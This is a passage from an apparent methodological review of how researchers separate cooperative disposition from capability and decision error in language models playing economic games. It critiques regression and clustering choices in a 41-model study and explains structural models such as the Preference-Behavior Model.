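With 41 models and one control, a partial correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.50, so the result is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Running every game another thousand times would make each model's score more precise but would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 41 models.

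*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collected 2,500 responses to test whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. It correctly averaged the responses by model and based its main intervals on the 25 averages.

Even 41 may overstate the number of independent observations, because models from one family share training data and methods. In Affonso's study, the four frontier Claude models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Counting them as four independent observations would exaggerate the evidence about how capability relates to cooperation.

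Evidence is mixed on how much a model's family affects its errors on knowledge questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if they share a developer or a base model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors among 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, but no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Clusters of similar models distort a correlation between models, but an error that every model shares doesn't, because it shifts all the scores together. Neither study measured cooperation, where Affonso's results suggest that at least some families cluster tightly.

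The 41 models in Kumar and colleagues' study came from 12 families, the largest of which had ten members. By a rough calculation, if family accounted for half of the variation in each of two scores, those 41 models would provide about as much information about the correlation as 20 independent ones. The interval around 0.22 would then run from about −0.26 to 0.6.

Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that gives each language a part shared with its family and a part of its own, then estimates one correlation between families and another between languages within a family. For AI models, a correlation between families might reflect developers' training choices, while one within families might reflect size. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the correlation between families would be estimated from only 12 families.

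### Six games and a research project

Kumar and colleagues' study is the most ambitious attempt to separate cooperativeness from capability with statistical controls. The 41 open models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model, in two groups of five, played each game 50 times in the standard version. Besides the weakest-link and resource games described earlier, the models played four others:

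- **Resource game with sanctions.** Players could pay to punish members of their own group who took too much.
- **Collective risk.** Players had to contribute 100 tokens between them over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.
- **O-ring.** Players paid to raise the quality of their own work, and one poor contribution could ruin the whole group's product.
- **Public goods.** Players divided tokens between themselves, their group and everyone.

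The first analysis predicted each model's position on a scale from 0 (the group's best outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), so a negative association means that a higher value of the predictor goes with more cooperative play.

| Predictor | Change in distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increase in size | −0.058 | −0.099 to −0.016 |
| Version trained to reason | +0.021 | −0.067 to +0.110 |
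| MATH-500 score, one standard deviation higher | +0.011 | −0.050 to +0.073 |
| Prompt to consider what other players think | −0.035 | −0.040 to −0.030 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | +0.003 | −0.002 to +0.008 |

Size has a modest effect, since going from the smallest model to the largest would reduce the distance by about 0.12. The paper's text gives a coefficient of 0.051, slightly smaller than the one in its table. Scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had no clear effect. These results favor Kumar and colleagues' view that ability explains only part of how models play.

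The mathematics scores look like a poor control for capability. Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.2% on MATH-500, below the 55.2% of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller and older model. On GPQA Diamond, the same two models scored 81.7% and 22.9%, respectively. The odd mathematics result probably reflects the test run more than the model's ability. An error like this weakens the estimated effect of capability, so more of the real effect remains in the correlations among cooperative behaviors after the adjustment.

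Differences between families are also hard to attribute to disposition. Gemma 4 was the most cooperative family, with a distance 0.138 below what its size and the other predictors would suggest. But its four models also had the four highest scores in the sample on IFEval, a test of how exactly a model follows instructions, and this first analysis didn't control for those scores.

### From games to teamwork

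Kumar and colleagues then had teams of agents do data analysis projects. Four teams, sharing one budget, worked in succession to prepare the data, build a predictive model, evaluate it and write a report. The projects covered four subjects, including changes in animal populations and faults in industrial sensors. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness across 3,473 combinations of model, project, budget and other settings.

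The researchers used a two-level statistical model to predict these grades. The lower level treats a model's average score in a game as a noisy measurement of its true average, and trusts the measurement less if the scores varied a lot or came from few runs:

observed game average = true game average + sampling error

The upper level predicts the grade from the true averages in all six games, the conditions of the project and five controls:

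grade = constant + game effects + project effects + control effects + noise

The controls were IFEval, MATH-500, the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro, model size, and whether the model was a reasoning variant. The next table shows how much each grade (0 to 1) changed when a game or benchmark score rose by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
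|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Resource game: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Resource game with sanctions: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: given to the group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring: amount withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| IFEval | +0.005 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
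| MMLU-Pro | +0.014 | −0.094 | −0.154 |
| MATH-500 | +0.001* | +0.020 | +0.109 |
| Size | +0.004* | +0.045 | +0.081 |

The paper's text describes MMLU-Pro's effect on accuracy as negative, but its table has +0.014.

The lower level corrects for error in the game scores, which were already precise. The largest standard error was about a quarter of the spread between models, so sampling noise accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in a game score. The benchmark scores enter the equation as if they were exact, and error in these controls allows confounding to remain. Kumar and colleagues call the true game averages "behavioral dispositions", but the equation does not separate willingness from competence. If a model contributes too much because it misread the rules, its average would still be counted as a disposition to contribute that much.

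### Is cooperativeness more than general ability?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability", but the signs of the coefficients don't fit a single cooperative disposition that helps teams. It is reasonably clear which play is more cooperative in four games (the weakest-link game, the two resource games and the public goods game), which gives 12 combinations of game and grade. More cooperative play went with a better grade in four combinations and a worse grade in seven. In the remaining combination, the coefficient's interval includes zero.

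Some of these reversals may be artifacts. The two resource games are nearly the same, but their estimated effects on quality are +0.651 and −0.520. Large coefficients with opposite signs often appear when two predictors are nearly identical, because the regression then depends on the small differences between them. When the researchers estimated the game averages without the project grades, the coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261. A change of this size makes the original numbers hard to trust, although the researchers describe the results as stable because the signs mostly stayed the same.

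The paper also links higher withdrawals in the O-ring game with disengagement from the team, but under the game's rules, players contribute by withdrawing units. A player gives up one point for each unit withdrawn, and each unit improves the group's work. A free rider withdraws nothing, and the best common choice is 6 out of 10. The negative coefficients could therefore mean that models that overinvest produce worse reports, or that models that free ride produce better ones.

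Several of the games also reward competence. In the weakest-link, collective-risk and O-ring games, a selfish player should do its share if that share is essential and it expects everyone else to do theirs. In the collective-risk game, a player who gives 10 of its 100 tokens keeps the other 90 if the group meets its target, while one who gives nothing keeps 50 on average if the group misses it. A selfish player can therefore score high in these games through good planning and confidence in the other players.

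Kumar and colleagues' description of individual models partly fits this explanation. Small models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B tended to choose extremes in every game. They took almost everything from the shared resource but contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where about 1 was enough. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B contributed 1.0 to 2.1 tokens, much closer to what the group needed. But they took only about half of what they could from the shared resource, where a competent, selfish player would take the maximum. So greater skill at pursuing their own interests doesn't fully explain the larger models' behavior, and a real difference in disposition is possible.

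### Thousands of grades from 41 models

Each model has a single set of game and benchmark scores, so the 3,473 grades are matched to only 41 different sets. The number of conditions per model ranged from 6 for the largest Gemma 4 to 179 for a small Granite model. Grades for the same model resemble each other for reasons that no predictor captures, such as how well the model uses the software tools. An analysis should allow for this by giving each model its own deviation from the prediction. The first analysis did this, but the printed equation for the project grades has no term for it.

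The intervals suggest that the calculation had none either. MATH-500 scores vary only between models, while the researchers varied the prompt about other players' thoughts within each model. In the first analysis, the interval for MATH-500 was about 12 times as wide as the interval for the prompt. In the analysis of accuracy, it was slightly narrower than the prompt's. An interval that narrow makes sense only if the calculation treated the 3,473 grades as independent evidence about MATH-500.

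The true uncertainty is probably several times larger than the table implies. If a quarter of the unexplained variation in accuracy came from differences between models, the margin of error for a predictor such as IFEval would be at least 0.01, rather than 0.003. IFEval's effect of +0.005 would then be indistinguishable from zero. The effects of the weakest-link game and the resource game with sanctions, both about 0.02, would also be in doubt, because the analysis uses 11 overlapping predictors to explain differences between 41 models.

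Another analysis in the paper does use one value per model. It tests whether models that played more cooperatively also used more cooperative language with their teammates. After correction for multiple tests, none of the nine language themes, which included deference and joint action, was significantly related to how cooperatively the models played.

Kumar and colleagues warn that capability could drive both the game scores and the reports, and they describe the association they found as predictive, not causal. That description is fairer than the claim about general ability. The data support the narrower conclusion that model size and mathematics test scores don't fully account for how open models play these games. Disposition, strategic competence or the tendencies of particular model families could account for the rest.

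### What an adequate analysis would report

The most informative addition would be the correlations between games before and after controlling for capability, with the games grouped by whether a selfish agent should cooperate. The table shows the loading model's predictions for two games of the same kind and for two of different kinds. The predictions assume that capability loadings are −0.6 in games where a selfish agent should defect and +0.6 in games where it should cooperate, and that disposition is unrelated to capability.

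| Source of the correlations | Pair of games | No control | Index with reliability 0.7 | Perfect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | Same kind | +0.36 | +0.14 | 0 |
| Capability only | Different kinds | −0.36 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Capability, and disposition with loadings of 0.4 | Same kind | +0.52 | +0.36 | +0.25 |
| Capability, and disposition with loadings of 0.4 | Different kinds | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.25 |
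| Disposition only, with loadings of 0.6 | Either | +0.36 | +0.36 | +0.36 |

As the control improves, both correlations shrink towards zero if capability is the only cause, but move towards the same positive value if disposition matters too. The direction of change is therefore informative even when an imperfect index leaves some confounding. A researcher who reported only the controlled correlation for games of the same kind would see +0.14 or +0.36 and could not tell how much of it came from capability.

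The controls should include a test of strategic competence, such as finding the best reply to a known opponent, run at the same reasoning setting as the cooperation games. The researcher should also show how the results change under different assumptions about the reliability of each control. When calculating confidence intervals, the researcher should use models as the cases and account for model families, for example by repeatedly resampling whole families and recalculating the correlations.

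To support a claim about prediction, a researcher could leave out one model family at a time and predict its teamwork from the others, once with benchmarks alone and once with game scores added. Kumar and colleagues' data are public, so other researchers could run this test. If adding game scores improved predictions for the omitted families, the scores would be useful for choosing agents, whatever mixture of willingness and skill they measure.

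## Can preferences and decision errors be estimated together?

Statistical control starts with cooperation scores and tries to remove the effect of capability from them. Economists often use another approach, structural estimation, which starts with individual choices. The researcher writes one equation for what an agent values and another for how it makes mistakes, then fits both equations together to the agent's choices.

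### Making mistakes depend on their cost

The simple lapse correction described earlier assumes that an agent makes the same share of random choices in every game. It may be more realistic to assume that agents make fewer mistakes when the mistakes are more costly. The *logit choice rule* expresses this idea:

probability of an option = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options.

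The number β is the agent's precision. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the option it values most.

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used this rule to separate altruism from error in people. They gave each of 32 students 25 tokens per game in ten one-shot public goods games. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token contributed paid the contributor 2 or 4 cents and every other group member a separately chosen amount. The table shows the average number of tokens contributed in four of the games, all played in groups of four.

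| Contributor's loss per token | Each other member gains 2 cents | Each other member gains 6 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| 1 cent | 10.7 | 14.3 |

Students contributed more when contributing cost them less. Altruism could explain this, but so could error, because a selfish student who sometimes errs will do so more often when the loss is only 1 cent. Error alone doesn't explain why students also gave more when others gained more, since the contributor's loss stayed the same. Goeree and colleagues estimated two parameters for the students as a group, a weight on others' earnings and a precision, which together reproduced the pattern of contributions across all ten games. A richer version of the model showed that some students were more altruistic than others. A student who mistook the others' gains for their own would also have responded to them, so the design rules out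 random error as the only explanation but doesn't rule out every kind of confusion.

Researchers have begun to fit similar equations to language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated models' attitudes to risk from their choices between investment portfolios. Every model was risk-averse, but some accepted much more risk than others for a small increase in return.

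Games are harder because players also have to predict one another. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player follows the logit rule and correctly expects the others to do the same. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026) uses this idea to measure how far AI agents fall short of perfect rationality. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate reasoning ability from the effects of context in 22 language models.

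### The Preference-Behavior Model

The most complete attempt to estimate concern for others and decision errors together comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their Preference-Behavior Model first assigns a value to each possible outcome of a game:

value = {*m* × [(1 − *s*) × own payoff + *s* × partner's payoff] − *q* × payoff gap + *v* × environmental outcome} / 10.

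The material weight, *m*, is how much an agent cares about money going to either player, and the altruism share, *s*, is the fraction of that weight placed on the partner's money. An agent with *s* = 0 is selfish, and one with *s* = 0.5 values both players' money equally. The caring agent described at the start had to weight its partner's points more than two thirds as heavily as its own, which corresponds to *s* above 0.4.

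The inequality weight, *q*, is positive for an agent that dislikes a gap between the payoffs and negative for one that likes it. The environmental weight, *v*, applies to a separate outcome that the games show alongside the money. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *v* must add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling all three weights and halving β would predict the same choices, so the data could not determine the weights or β.

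Five further parameters describe how an agent turns these values into choices.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision, β | How reliably the agent picks options with higher values |
| Discount factor | How much later rounds count compared with the current one, from 0 to 1 |
| One-step planning, ω | The share of decisions in which the agent considers only the current round |
| Repetition bias, *b* | A tendency to repeat its own previous action, or to avoid it if *b* is negative |
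| Lapse rate, ε | The share of choices made at random |

The discount factor is different from the continuation probability, since the games had a known length of one to five rounds.

In each round, an agent chooses a number from 0 to 10. The calculation first works out the value of all 11 actions over the remaining rounds, then works it out again for the current round alone. It converts each set of values into probabilities with the logit rule, adding *b* to the exponent for the action the agent chose last time. Finally, it combines them:

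probability of an action = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × long-range probability + ω × one-step probability] + ε/11.

Precision and lapses produce different patterns of error. A selfish agent with a β of 20 picks the better of two options 88% of the time if they differ by one token and 99.8% of the time if they differ by three. An agent that only lapses errs equally often in both cases.

### Selfishness or short planning

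An invented two-round game shows why the two sets of parameters need to be estimated together. A player who contributes a token in the first round loses 1 point immediately, and both players receive 0.8 points in the second round. The table shows what contributing is worth to three agents that care only about money, and what it would be worth if the 0.8 points arrived immediately.

| Agent | Return arrives next round | Return arrives at once |
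|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Values both players equally, plans ahead | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Values both players equally, considers only the current round | −0.5 | +0.3 |

When the return is delayed, the selfish agent and the shortsighted caring agent both contribute nothing. A researcher who assumed that every agent plans ahead would call both selfish. When the return is immediate, the shortsighted agent contributes and the selfish one still doesn't, so a researcher with data from both versions can tell them apart.

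Abels and colleagues apply the same principle to real data. For each candidate set of parameters, they calculate the probability of each choice a language model made and multiply these probabilities together. They combine the result with *priors*, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about how plausible different parameter values are. This produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. If both selfishness and short planning can explain a language model's choices, the range for its altruism share should be wide.

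### Three dilemmas and 15 choice tasks

Abels and colleagues tested three open language models of similar size: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games with a scripted partner, whose rule the prompt disclosed:

- a two-player public goods game
- a collective-risk game, where the players might lose some of their money in a round if their contributions fell short of a target
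- a shared-resource game, where too much effort reduced everyone's returns and could exhaust the resource.

Each game had 500 scenarios, which differed in length, initial wealth, payoffs and the partner's rule. The language models played 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once each.

They also completed 15 choice tasks without an active partner. They divided money with a passive recipient in six of these, including the slider task, and chose between money and an environmental cause in the other nine.

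The researchers repeated everything with 24 personas and once without a persona. The personas are instructions that describe what the agent should care about, for example only its own money or only other people's. The researchers can use them to check the method because they know which preferences they asked for.

The estimates broadly matched the instructions. Averaged over games, personas with an intended altruism share of 0 had an estimated share of 0.05, and those with an intended share of 1 had one of 0.93. Smaller differences were harder to recover. Intended material weights of one third and one half produced nearly identical estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cared only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

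### Generous in allocation tasks, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three language models had an estimated altruism share of about 0.5 in the choice tasks and close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment more weight in the tasks than in the games.

To check that this difference mattered for behavior, Abels and colleagues used the estimates from the choice tasks to predict decisions in the last round of each game. The language models kept more money than predicted. Since no rounds follow the last one, poor planning can't fully explain this.

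Two problems discussed earlier may have contributed to the gap. A partner with a disclosed rule may look like a program that can't benefit from money, and allocation tasks may lead a language model to recall the approved answer. The study used only one description of each game, so it can't show how much of the gap depends on wording.

The inequality weight was close to zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues found a strong dislike of inequality in other language models. The difference may come from their formula, which had no term for the recipient's gains, so any giving counted as dislike of inequality. The Preference-Behavior Model allows both motives, and its allocation tasks include choices where equality and the total payoff favor different options. An estimated preference therefore depends on which motives the equation includes.

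### Prediction from one game to another

Abels and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters improved predictions of choices in held-out scenarios. Estimating preferences and errors together predicted these choices better than assuming the intended preferences and estimating only the errors. It also did better on most measures than estimating preferences while assuming that the agent almost never errs.

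They then used parameters from one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another, and compared these predictions with those for an agent that perfectly pursues its persona's preferences. The predictions from transferred parameters were usually correct at least as often. They were slightly less accurate only for Qwen when predicting the shared-resource game, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the shared-resource game. Parameters from the collective-risk game predicted each of the other two games better than those two predicted each other.

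The transferred parameters also assigned higher probabilities to the language models' choices than the comparison agent did. But a realistic error rate would improve the predictions even if the preferences were no better, because the comparison agent almost never makes mistakes, so any unexpected choice counts heavily against it.

The researchers transferred preferences and error parameters together, so the predictions could have succeeded because precision or a habit of repeating actions carried over, rather than preferences. A sharper test would transfer only the preferences and re-estimate the error parameters in the new game, then transfer only the error parameters and re-estimate the preferences.

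Preference estimates from different games correlated across personas, often about as strongly as they correlated with the intended preferences. But the prompts for both games included the same persona text. If one persona is instructed to help others and another to ignore them, their altruism estimates should differ in both games even if the language model has no disposition of its own. The correlations show that instructions have consistent effects. For inequality, estimates from two games usually matched each other more closely than they matched the instructions, so language models may also depart from their instructions in consistent ways.

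### Tests where more is not always better

The Preference-Behavior Model needs games with known payoffs, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with ordinary test questions. The method is based on *item response theory*, the standard way to estimate ability and question difficulty together. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index is a version of the same theory.

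More ability never reduces the chance of success in such an equation, but more of a propensity can. Someone who takes too many risks and someone who takes too few may both choose badly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit, L, and an upper limit, U:

chance of success = A × σ(*a* × (propensity − L)) × σ(*a* × (U − propensity)).

As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, σ is an S-shaped curve. The parameter *a* sets how sharply the chance of success changes near each limit, and the researchers make it larger when the range is narrow. The constant A makes success certain in the middle of the range. If a question's range is −1 to +1, an agent at 0 always succeeds, an agent at +1 succeeds about 57% of the time, and an agent at +2 about 7%. When U is infinite, the equation becomes the usual one for ability.

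To keep ability from affecting the estimates, the researchers wrote easy questions. Two of the three options reflected opposite biases, and the third was a poor choice for anyone. An agent that often picks the third option is probably making mistakes for reasons other than bias.

The researchers measured four propensities in 12 language models: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer without enough knowledge. They prompted the models to show each propensity at seven strengths, and in most cases the estimates closely followed the prompts. One exception was Llama 3.2, which remained reluctant to answer without enough knowledge even when prompted to do so. The researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the instruction or unable to follow it.

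Ratings of what each question demanded also helped predict which questions a language model would get right. On a set with many unanswerable questions, adding propensity ratings to 18 capability ratings raised prediction accuracy by about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was similar on six ordinary benchmarks when the benchmark was new to the prediction method, but close to zero when it was not. Because the propensity ratings describe the questions, the gain is only indirect evidence that the models' estimated propensities predict their behavior.

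None of the four propensities was cooperativeness. Romero and colleagues have since written 420 questions about it but have not yet used them to estimate any AI system's level. Their scale runs from −3, for an agent that refuses nearly all joint work, to +3, for one that cooperates almost no matter what it loses. Level 0 is a "Strategic Collaborator", which cooperates if and only if joint work raises expected value.

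A competent, selfish agent could score 0 on this scale, so the scale doesn't measure a disposition to cooperate as defined here. It may still be useful for choosing an agent. One sample question offers a choice between processing 50 files, which is the optimal share, and processing 90 to relieve a partner at the risk of a crash. The correct answer is 50, even though processing 90 would be more cooperative.

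### Ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used another structural method, a *measurement layout*, which infers an agent's abilities from its scores and each task's demands. They applied it to a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for Melting Pot, a collection of simulated two-dimensional worlds. The agents faced unfamiliar partners in 51 new scenarios.

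The contest's organizers had recorded which of 16 cooperative demands each scenario made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of them and estimated a separate ability for each. They also estimated a "base chance" that applies where a demand is absent:

expected score = product of seven numbers, one for each demand,

where each number is the relevant ability if the scenario makes that demand and the base chance if it doesn't. Because the numbers are multiplied, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. With a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5, the expected score is 0.48 in a scenario with no demands and 0.27 in one that demands only reciprocity.

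Higher-scoring agents tended to have a higher base chance, but some were worse at reciprocating and following conventions than lower-scoring ones. The contest's winner used a hand-written strategy tailored to particular worlds. An agent could therefore score well in a contest meant to measure cooperation largely by being competent at tasks that required little cooperation.

The profiles leave out demands that were not associated with lower scores, and the researchers interpreted profiles only for agents whose scores the method predicted reasonably well. Time pressure, choosing partners and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, so an estimated ability to handle time pressure could equally be an ability to choose partners. The method also can't distinguish an agent that is unable to reciprocate from one that is able but unwilling, because both score badly when a scenario demands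 reciprocity.

### Separating values from errors

All of these methods are limited in what they can learn from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behavior is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable way of making decisions. For example, an agent that always defects in one-shot games may want points and choose well, or it may want to lose points and always pick the worst action for that goal.

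Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, so more data or better predictions can't show which is right. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the two are about equally simple. To tell them apart, researchers have to add assumptions about how agents decide.

The Preference-Behavior Model excludes the second explanation by requiring β to be zero or positive, so an agent can't systematically choose what it values least. This assumption is reasonable, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method still doesn't guarantee a unique separation between preferences and errors.

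Under such assumptions, some choices are much more informative than others. One-round games remove the effect of planning. Repeating the same scenario ten times shows how much an agent's choices vary. In some public goods scenarios, contributing helps the partner but harms the environment, which separates two motives that would otherwise favor the same action.

The collective-risk game also varies whether a selfish player should contribute. Suppose the partner's contribution leaves the group *d* tokens short of the target. Covering the shortfall is profitable if *d* is less than 10 × (chance of a loss) × (share of money lost). With a 90% chance of losing everything, a selfish player should cover up to eight missing tokens. With a 10% chance of losing a quarter, it should cover none. Contributions in the second case are evidence that the player cares about something other than its own money,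 while contributions in the first may be strategic.

The priors matter when the choices are not informative enough. Abels and colleagues' priors give more weight to agents that plan ahead and make few errors, but equal weight to every altruism share. They give only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that an agent almost entirely ignores later rounds (ω above 0.9 or a discount factor below 0.1). With data only from the invented game with delayed returns, these priors would strongly favor classifying the shortsighted caring agent as selfish. The priors should matter much less with hundreds of varied scenarios, but a researcher could check this by repeating the analysis with priors that make short planning more likely.

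A wrong assumption about what the agent expects its partner to do can cause a similar mistake. Abels and colleagues told the language models the partner's rule and used the same rule in their calculations, but in most studies the agent has to guess. If a selfish agent defects because it wrongly expects its partner to defect, and the researcher assumes it expects cooperation, the researcher has to attribute the defection to different preferences or to an error such as short planning.

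Errors that the equations leave out can also distort the estimates. The Preference-Behavior Model includes a habit of repeating one's own last action but not a habit of copying the partner's. The older language models that de Melo and colleagues tested seemed to copy their partners even in a harmony game, where copying lost them points. Fitting the model to such behavior would have to attribute the copying to other parameters, possibly including altruism.

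### Three language models and a general factor

To find a general factor of cooperativeness, researchers need many agents that differ in their dispositions. Abels and colleagues tested three language models, too few for even a correlation of 0.99 between two games to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Without personas, all three models also had altruism shares near zero in every game, so there was little variation for a factor to explain.

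Treating each persona as a separate agent would produce many more cases, but a factor in those data would mostly reflect the instructions. In addition, *m*, *q* and *v* must add up to 1, so a language model with a higher environmental weight must have a lower weight on something else. Some correlations between the weights therefore result from the arithmetic. Abels and colleagues recommend using ratios to study those trade-offs, such as how many tokens an environmental unit is worth to the agent.

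The method could address the confound more directly than a capability index can if it were applied to dozens of language models from different families, all tested without personas. The estimates of precision, planning and lapses would measure competence in the games themselves, and researchers could check whether the altruism share still correlates across games after controlling for them. That analysis would also have to account for the uncertainty in each estimate. If the choices can't fully separate selfishness from short planning, an error in one estimate causes an error in the other, and the same error in two games could look like a shared disposition.
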